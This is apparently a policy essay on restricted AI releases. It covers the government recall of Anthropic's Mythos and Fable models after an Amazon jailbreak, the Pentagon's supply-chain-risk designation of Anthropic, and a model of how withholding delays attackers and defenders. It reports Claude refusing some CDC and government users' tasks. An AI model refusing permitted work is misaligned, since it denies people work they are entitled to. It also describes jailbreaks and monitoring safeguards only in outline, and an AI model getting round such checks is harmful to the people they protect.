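Alex Stamos, a security expert and former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already pose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. He said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order.

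Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government published no evidence against it. The public evidence on the Amazon report favours Anthropic. The government could still reasonably have worried about a more serious jailbreak, since Fable 5 was a public release of a model whose full abilities Anthropic considered too dangerous for general use.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return to a limited group, which *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. For a few days, Mythos 5 was therefore available while Fable 5, the safer version with more safeguards, was not. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes some sense if officials trusted the vetting of known users more than they trusted classifiers.

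The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to some American organisations and was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones.

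Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company, which had set conditions for its partners, now made commitments to the government that had just taken its product off the market. It promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these promises extended work already under way.

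Anthropic also proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would consider how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability. An agreed scale could have let both sides argue about the order with evidence, though officials would still have had to decide how high a score justifies a recall.

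### GPT-5.6 Sol and the approved customers

The government acted earlier with OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to limit the release to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

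OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave access to about 20 unnamed customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared names with the government and received feedback. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

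The administration feared that criminals or hostile states would use the model for cyberattacks. A source told Gold that both the administration and OpenAI considered Sol "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI's own test results were less alarming. Sol found flaws in the Firefox and Chromium browsers, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that tests could not cover every way of using the model or combining it with other tools.

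In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from businesses, foreign partners and cyber defenders. TechCentral reports that Altman had no objection to extensive safety testing, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI was already limiting a security model to customers it had approved, so his objection was to who chose them.

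The request to OpenAI and the order to Anthropic did not follow a settled procedure. On 2 June President Donald Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and agencies had not yet worked out the details. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but the recent treatment of Anthropic gave it a reason not to.

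Critics described the result as a licensing system that no law had established. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, said the government was using old legal powers to create a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, complained that the system had no consistent rules and no firm limits on state power. A company that lost access to the market had no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal.

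Many of these critics accepted that the state should have some power over releases, so the disagreement was mostly about procedure and evidence. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety, told Gold that governments may properly recall dangerous products, including AI models, if they do so openly and fairly. Anthropic wanted a law that let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

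Anthropic's own warnings had helped bring the government in. The investor David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said the company's chief executive had come to Washington and described Mythos as a cyber weapon, which "got everyone really worried". Sacks meant this as a criticism, though he conceded the warning had some truth in it. A developer that withholds a model because of a danger to national security gives officials a reason to ask who receives it. Relations were already poor because Anthropic was suing the government in a dispute over the military's use of Claude.

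The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Sol while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI began the public release on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release (Quartz, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, thought the decision formalised a practice of government approval for the most advanced models.

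Senators raised a similar objection in August in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which the Office of Senator Schiff published. They acknowledged that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns, but argued that even justified interventions do wider harm if the standards behind them are opaque or unpredictable. They also objected that the Commerce Department and Anthropic had negotiated for 18 days out of public view. The text on Senator Warner's site (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) adds that officials must keep Congress fully informed when they use powers delegated by Congress, such as export controls.

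By then the administration had finished a voluntary framework for testing the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. Gioino (2026) reports that Senate Democrats blamed the administration's unclear approach for driving American companies towards cheaper Chinese AI. Unpredictable access could well lead companies to switch, but a lower price is also reason enough to do so.

### Access through finished products

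Anthropic next looked for ways to let more defenders benefit from Mythos without direct access to it. On 21 August 2026, it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that business customers could scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. Customers choose the code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they cannot use the product to ask Mythos for anything else, such as a program that exploits one of the flaws.

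This is a narrow form of Shevlane's structured access. It still requires some trust, since a description of a flaw can also help someone who wants to exploit it. Anthropic limits the risk by letting customers scan only code they own. Security companies could also apply to build Mythos into their own products on similar terms.

### Three levels of vetted access

On 6 October Anthropic replaced its case-by-case expansion with a public application system. It moved existing Glasswing members to the most permissive of three levels, each of which includes Mythos and other Claude models with reduced safeguards. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the requirements.

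| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Security teams and individual researchers | Organisations that specialise in simulated attacks, or have a team that does | Organisations that test systems such as power grids |
| Main uses | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Penetration tests and writing exploits | High-risk tests of critical infrastructure |
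| Main checks | Identity and basic account security | The same, plus proof of expertise, background checks and controlled devices | Stricter device security and a review with the US government |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individual applicants must provide government identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and describe their work. In-house teams that apply for Red Team Access must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. This matters because an authorised test and a crime can involve the same commands, so Anthropic could not reliably tell them apart from the traffic.

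At every level, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data, physical damage and attacks that overload a service. Members may use the program only for their own organisation's security unless Anthropic separately approves a service for customers, and those customers may not direct the model themselves. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

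Anthropic vets applicants, monitors their use and can revoke their access, so both *p* and *L* are much higher than under BLOOM's licence. The identity checks make it harder to apply under a false name, but a determined group could still steal an approved member's login, which is one reason for the rules on devices and passwords.

Monitoring has some gaps. Members must normally let Anthropic keep their data, but organisations that already have an exemption can use the program without doing so. Anthropic plans a system that would automatically check these organisations' traffic while the records stay in storage they control. Until it is available, Anthropic has to rely more heavily on its initial vetting of these members.

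The US government takes part only in reviews for Specialized Access, a narrower role than it had in June. Applicants for the other levels deal with Anthropic, so a company still decides which security researchers may use some of the strongest tools for their work. Applicants can at least see from the published requirements what evidence to provide, whereas the first Glasswing partners and OpenAI's 20 approved customers had no such requirements to consult.

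### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI has taken a similar approach, but with separate models for security work. It introduced a restricted model called GPT-5.4-Cyber about a week after Mythos Preview. At the end of April, Altman announced a successor for approved users. Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026) describes the successor as a response to Mythos. Altman said OpenAI would work with the government and the industry on "trusted access for cyber".

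For the general public, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers that check its answers as it writes them. In higher-risk cases, the system can pause while a larger model reads the conversation, then withhold the answer. Fable 5 instead passes blocked requests to an older model, so the user usually gets some reply. OpenAI also reviews suspicious accounts across several conversations, for much the same reason that Anthropic keeps data for 30 days.

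The companies differed more in timing. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for two months while it built safeguards for the next version, whereas OpenAI had planned to release Sol widely from the start. Someone Anthropic turns away can apply to OpenAI, so the cost of a substitute, *S*, depends on how strictly both companies vet applicants and how soon anyone can download a comparable model.

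In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again as one underlying model. Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply to use Mythos 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of the price of Mythos Preview. Test results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* show how quickly the company's public models are gaining the abilities it restricts. On a test of simulated cyberattacks, the publicly sold Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, the previous restricted model, and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. By December Anthropic was selling everyone models of similar strength to the one it had withheld in April, and vetting mainly gave applicants permission to use them with fewer safeguards.

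## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a customer that refuses the conditions

When the US government restricted Mythos and Fable in June 2026, Anthropic was already suing it over two older conditions of its own. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out two military uses. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop both conditions. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

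### Two forbidden uses

On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

The first limit covers **mass domestic surveillance**, but Anthropic accepts lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work. Amodei was worried about surveillance of Americans that is already legal, which a promise to obey the law would not prevent. The government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can automatically combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and do this for a whole population.

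The second limit covers **fully autonomous weapons**, which select and attack targets with no human involved. It does not cover partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. This limit could therefore be lifted as the technology improves, while the limit on surveillance is a matter of principle.

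Anthropic allowed many other uses. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations among them.

### "All lawful uses"

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the negotiations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

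The Pentagon held that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He called their concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would ever hold "any veto power" over the department.

Two episodes had made officials uneasy. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about Claude's part in an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

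Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. He refused, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

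Before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a risk. The next day Michael, who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

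### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two similar laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
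| Conduct the law covers | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious additions, extracting data or other manipulation |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Struck the designation down | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole rationale came from Michael's four-page memo. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated this as direct evidence of retaliation for speech, which violates the First Amendment. She also found that the government should have heard from Anthropic before acting, and that Hegseth had no legal power to ban contractors from all business with the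 company. The two limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

The appeals court had been less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing military technology during an active conflict.

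The D.C. Circuit's final ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), depended largely on the word "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but they held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

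Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), she read "manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and would have limited it to subversive or deceptive acts. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

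The two laws differ, so both rulings on the statutes can stand, but the courts' views of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. The D.C. majority noted that the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy from Anthropic and kept negotiating after Amodei's articles, and inferred that the refusal must have been the cause. Without the refusal there would have been no dispute. But Michael's memo gives Anthropic's press statements as a reason for the designation, so it is hard to believe that speech played no part. Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's wider orders, which are harder to explain as purchasing decisions.

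On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes the company's argument that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. The designation remains in force while the court decides.

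### When the means of enforcement counts as the risk

Anthropic can enforce its conditions on ordinary customers because it hosts Claude. In his memo, Michael assumed that Anthropic had similar power over the military's version and warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation.

The evidence in California contradicted this. The Pentagon uses a version of Claude called Claude Gov, which runs on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Once it is running, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users type. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot block anything. The Northern District of California therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". The chance of detection, *p* in the inequality *G* < *p* × *L*, was close to zero, much as it was for military users of Llama.

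Anthropic does control how it trains the next model. In court, the government shifted its argument to that control, saying the company could secretly build its moral and policy judgements into a model before delivering it. The D.C. Circuit accepted a similar concern. It noted that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of values, and that Claude's restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once.

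The best-documented incident is less alarming than that suggests. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it, although tests may not reveal how it will respond to situations nobody thought to try.

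The government conceded in California that Claude posed no greater technical risk than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so the D.C. court's definition could cover them. The National Law Review suggests the definition could also cover ordinary software companies. A supplier can "deny" access if it can cut off a customer for not paying, and can "manipulate" the product if it sends out updates.

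This leaves a developer with two poor ways to impose conditions on the Pentagon. It can put them only in the contract, where it has almost no way to notice a breach, or build them into the model or the delivery system, which gives the Pentagon grounds to call the developer a supply-chain risk. A technical limit that the Pentagon had agreed to and tested might avoid the second problem, because Katsas was concerned about Claude refusing tasks that the department considered authorised, but the Pentagon would first have to be willing to accept the condition.

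### What OpenAI agreed to

In February 2026 the Pentagon seemed to have good reason to compromise. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, wrote in a primer reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic and the Department of War* that Anthropic was then the only AI company whose models worked in classified settings. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests replacing it would take some work.

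Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth's January order required such contracts to permit any lawful use. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He apologised for the memo in an Anthropic statement after it leaked, and he is hardly a neutral judge of a rival's contract. But Mowshowitz also argues, in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, that the contract language OpenAI published offers almost no protection. He asks whether it lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models to analyse commercially available data at scale. Amodei gives this as an example of surveillance that is already legal, so a contract that forbids only illegal surveillance would allow it.

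Meta had already exempted national security users from its own ban on military use. The America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* notes that Palantir replaced Google when Google backed out of military work, and says hundreds of companies would now take the contract Anthropic turned down. The number may be rhetorical, since few companies can build a model as capable as Claude, but the Pentagon needed only one replacement and found it in OpenAI the same day.

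Anthropic's conditions therefore limited what the military could do with Claude but did not stop it from getting other AI to use for any lawful purpose. They might have had more effect if rivals had insisted on the same terms. A group of employees from two of those rivals, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

The government also came back to Anthropic, which it had just called a security risk, when the company had a model that officials could not easily get elsewhere. In April, while the designation was still in force, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos. White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together on it. The cost of a substitute, *S*, was low for a general assistant but high for Mythos.

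### Whether a company should limit what a government does

The condition on autonomous weapons is the easier one to defend. Anthropic knows a good deal about how Claude fails, and a manufacturer may reasonably refuse to sell a part for a use in which it expects the part to fail. The Pentagon could answer that it tests its own weapons and is responsible for the results, but it would still be relying on a model whose maker had warned that the model was not ready for that use.

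The surveillance condition reflects a political judgement that the law permits too much surveillance. The America First Policy Institute argues that Anthropic should take this complaint to Congress rather than settle it in a contract. *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Schneier on Security, 2026) has little sympathy for the Pentagon but proposes much the same remedy. It argues that a company's refusal is not a permanent or sturdy barrier, and that the public needs new legal limits on the military if it objects to such surveillance.

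A law would bind OpenAI too. Until Congress passes one, a company has to decide whether to help with something legal that it considers wrong. Few people think a company must help. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the Pentagon's side, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that takes on critical military work while keeping control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what the system will do.

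This objection is weaker when the contract forbids a use from the beginning, because commanders can plan around the limit, as they would with any equipment that lacks a feature. It is stronger when they must call the supplier for permission during an operation, because the company then has a real say in military decisions. Anthropic says it wanted only the first kind of rule, covering "high-level usage areas". Michael's account of the December meeting describes something closer to the second, although Anthropic apparently meant the calls as a way to relax its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

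### Whether a government may punish a company for its terms

Both sides agree that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude. Amodei called this the department's prerogative, and Lin said the same. Mowshowitz, who strongly opposed the designation, called ending the contract over six months a perfectly reasonable solution. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals judges that the government could simply decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs. The dispute is about the further penalties.

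The Pentagon had one good reason to do more than end its own contract. Many of its contractors build Claude into products they sell to the military, so Claude would have remained in its systems. This justifies asking contractors to keep Claude out of military work, but not Hegseth's original ban on all business with Anthropic, which would have applied to a contractor's civilian products. Government lawyers later interpreted the designation in the California case much more narrowly, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for non-military work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

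By then the orders had done some harm. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic warned that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than its Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $200 million. The D.C. majority was sceptical about the damage to Anthropic's reputation, because the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

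That growth shows that Anthropic could afford to refuse, but it is weak evidence that another company could. The Pentagon could penalise a developer for proposing terms, whereas in the earlier cases it was the developer who could penalise a customer for breaking them. On the majority's reading, the Pentagon could do so even if the terms were lawful and the developer acted in good faith. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. A smaller developer that earned most of its revenue from defence contractors would have a strong reason to accept "all lawful uses" without asking for conditions.

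## How partial openness compares with full release and full secrecy

The seven cases range from licences on files that anyone could download to two clauses in a military contract.

| Case | What the developer withheld | Condition | How long it stayed exclusive | Breaches seen | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The larger weights | Research contracts with four partners | Six months | None reported | OpenAI published the full weights |
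| BLOOM and Stable Diffusion | Nothing | A list of forbidden uses | Never exclusive | Sexual images of real people, made with image generators | No known lawsuit by a developer |
| Llama | Weights, at first | Research use, later a use policy | One week | A leak, then military research in China | Meta opened downloads and exempted US defence users |
| AlphaFold 3 | Code and weights | Non-commercial use | A few months on common tasks, about two years on the hardest | None reported | Rivals published open models, and the next system stayed secret |
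| Claude Code | Source code | No ethical condition | 13 months between two accidental exposures | Anthropic's own packaging error | A partial rewrite overnight |
| Claude Mythos | Everything except hosted access | Defensive use by vetted organisations | Two months until a public version, about five until a comparable open model | Unauthorised users on the first day | A public application system |
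| The Pentagon | Permission for two uses | No mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | OpenAI signed a deal the day talks failed | None known, but Anthropic could not see the use | The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk |

Leaks ended the exclusivity of Llama and Claude Code, outsiders re-created GPT-2 and much of AlphaFold 3, and competitors supplied substitutes for Mythos and for the Pentagon's Claude. The wait for a leak, re-creation or substitute was longest where rebuilding took scarce data and a lot of trial and error, as with AlphaFold 3's antibody predictions, and shortest where one person could pass on a file.

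No court enforced an ethical condition against a user in any of these cases. Researchers who published under their own names, like GPT-2's partners and AlphaFold 3's academic users, seem to have kept their terms most reliably. But AlphaFold 3's terms mostly protected a business. The BLOOM and Stable Diffusion licences contained long lists of ethical terms with almost no means of enforcing them. Mythos is the main exception, because Anthropic backed a condition about harm with identity checks, monitoring and the power to revoke access.

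A delay of a few months may still be worthwhile, depending on who has to wait and what everyone else does in the meantime.

### Whom a restriction delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer deciding how to release an existing system that has both good and harmful uses. Three groups matter in the model. Capable adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, will look for a substitute if they cannot get the system. Casual attackers mostly will not. Defenders are the many people and organisations that maintain software and protect networks.

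Commey gives capable adversaries and defenders each a rate at which they find an adequate substitute, *λ* for adversaries and *d* for defenders. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so Commey's starting values of *λ* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.70 a year mean average waits of about 12.6 months for adversaries and 17 for defenders. Rates for separate routes add up, so if theft had a rate of 0.30 and foreign releases 0.65 (invented figures), an adversary pursuing both would have a rate of 0.95.

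The chance that adversaries have a substitute by time *t* is

1 − e^(−*λt*)

and the same formula with *d* applies to defenders. After one year, the starting values give adversaries a 61% chance and defenders a 50% chance. Publishing the system at the start would have raised both to 100%. It would therefore have added 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders, so if the system is equally useful to both, defenders gain more from its release. The restriction held back the wrong side.

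This argument for openness works only when adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. In one of Commey's counterexamples, adversaries find them at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, so release benefits adversaries about 3.7 times as much as defenders. The argument also leaves out casual attackers, who had almost no chance of finding a substitute and so gain nearly the full benefit of a release. Publishing a system can narrow the gap between strong and weak groups and still increase the total danger.

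Commey compares four policies. The last column gives the share of 2,048 combinations of assumptions in which each policy came out best.

| Policy | What the developer does | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes the weights at once, with default safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders early access, then publishes safeguarded weights | 31.3% |
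| Controlled access | Offers only hosted or gated access | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes the weights at once, with few safeguards | 6.8% |

A policy's score is its benefits minus its harms, with later years counting for less. The score also includes a one-off penalty for irreversible losses, such as those from weights that nobody can recall. The combinations vary 13 inputs, including the two groups' speed, the amount of casual misuse and how well safeguards deter it.

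Commey chose the ranges for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so 43.6% is not the probability that a developer should publish. When Commey narrowed the ranges, controlled access ranked first only 7.7% of the time. When he widened them, it ranked first 32.3% of the time, just below safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

Whether controlled access came out best depended more on the assumption about casual misuse than on the adversaries' speed. It came out best in 2.5% of combinations when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. The share was 25.3% when adversaries were slowest and 12.9% when they were fastest. In this model, casual misuse therefore does more than hostile states to justify restricting access, although public argument about openness tends to focus on hostile states.

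Commey does not model full secrecy, since even under controlled access somebody outside the developer uses the system. Full secrecy would reduce casual misuse to almost nothing and stop adversaries from distilling a hosted model or buying access through intermediaries. Adversaries could still steal the weights, build their own system or wait for a foreign release, and outside defenders would get no help from the system.

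### The defenders' head start

Project Glasswing rested on the hope that defenders would repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Commey's formula for the chance of this is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where *μ* is the rate at which the selected defenders put protection in place, *λ* is again the adversaries' rate, and *τ* is the length of the window in years. The first part is the chance that defenders win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that somebody finishes the race before the developer publishes the weights.

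With *μ* = 2.5, *λ* = 0.95 and a window of one year, the first part is 2.5/3.45, or 0.72, and the second is 0.97, so defenders have about a 70% chance of being ready in time. With *μ* = 0.5 and *λ* = 4, defenders need two years on average while adversaries need three months, and the defenders' chance over the same one-year window is only about 11%.

Lengthening the window does little in either example. In the first, a second year raises the defenders' chance from 70% to 72%, while doubling their speed raises it to 84%. In the second, even an endless window would leave their chance at 11%. A developer funding a head start should probably spend the money on people who fix software, and Glasswing's long queue of unpatched flaws supports this conclusion.

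Even a published fix can help attackers, because it shows them where to look. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases of the browser, the model turned such fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. So *μ* has to include the time users take to receive the update.

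Z.ai itself tried a defender-first window. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. By 17 September the US government was assessing it as an open-weight model, so the window is unlikely to have lasted much more than a month. At Commey's starting rates, a one-month window gives defenders an 18% chance. The formula ignores leaks from the selected recipients, which occurred with both LLaMA and Mythos, so the true chance could be lower.

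### How far open models lag behind

Nobody has measured *λ* directly, but researchers have measured a related quantity, the time open-weight models take to match closed ones. They usually take an open model's test score and look up when a closed model first reached it.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), applies this method to hacking skills. So does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, which also tracks general ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an independent index of general ability.

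| Source | What it measured | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking skills | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking skills | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Leading models since January | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 177 days |

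AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. Barry's later figure is higher, but it is poor evidence that the gap has widened again because the two groups used different tests and models.

The lag also grows each day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither it nor the closed model it matched had changed. Raschka compares Kimi only with models the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

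The estimated lag of open models also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are private. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions or tune their models to suit them. If so, the shorter estimates understate the lag.

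Critics of the Mythos restriction have emphasised the narrowing gap between open and closed models. But Uren (2026) was premature in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had closed in on the frontier. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it appeared, but the US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

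By September the claim was closer to the truth. Writing for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had arrived. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that on one test of attacks against the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about open Chinese models, but it was also admitting that its own model's abilities were no longer exclusive. This happened in about five months, rather than the 6 to 12 that Anthropic had predicted.

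The gap could widen again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter American rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation. If that happens, *λ* will have fallen partly because governments and companies hindered the substitutes, rather than because any one developer withheld more.

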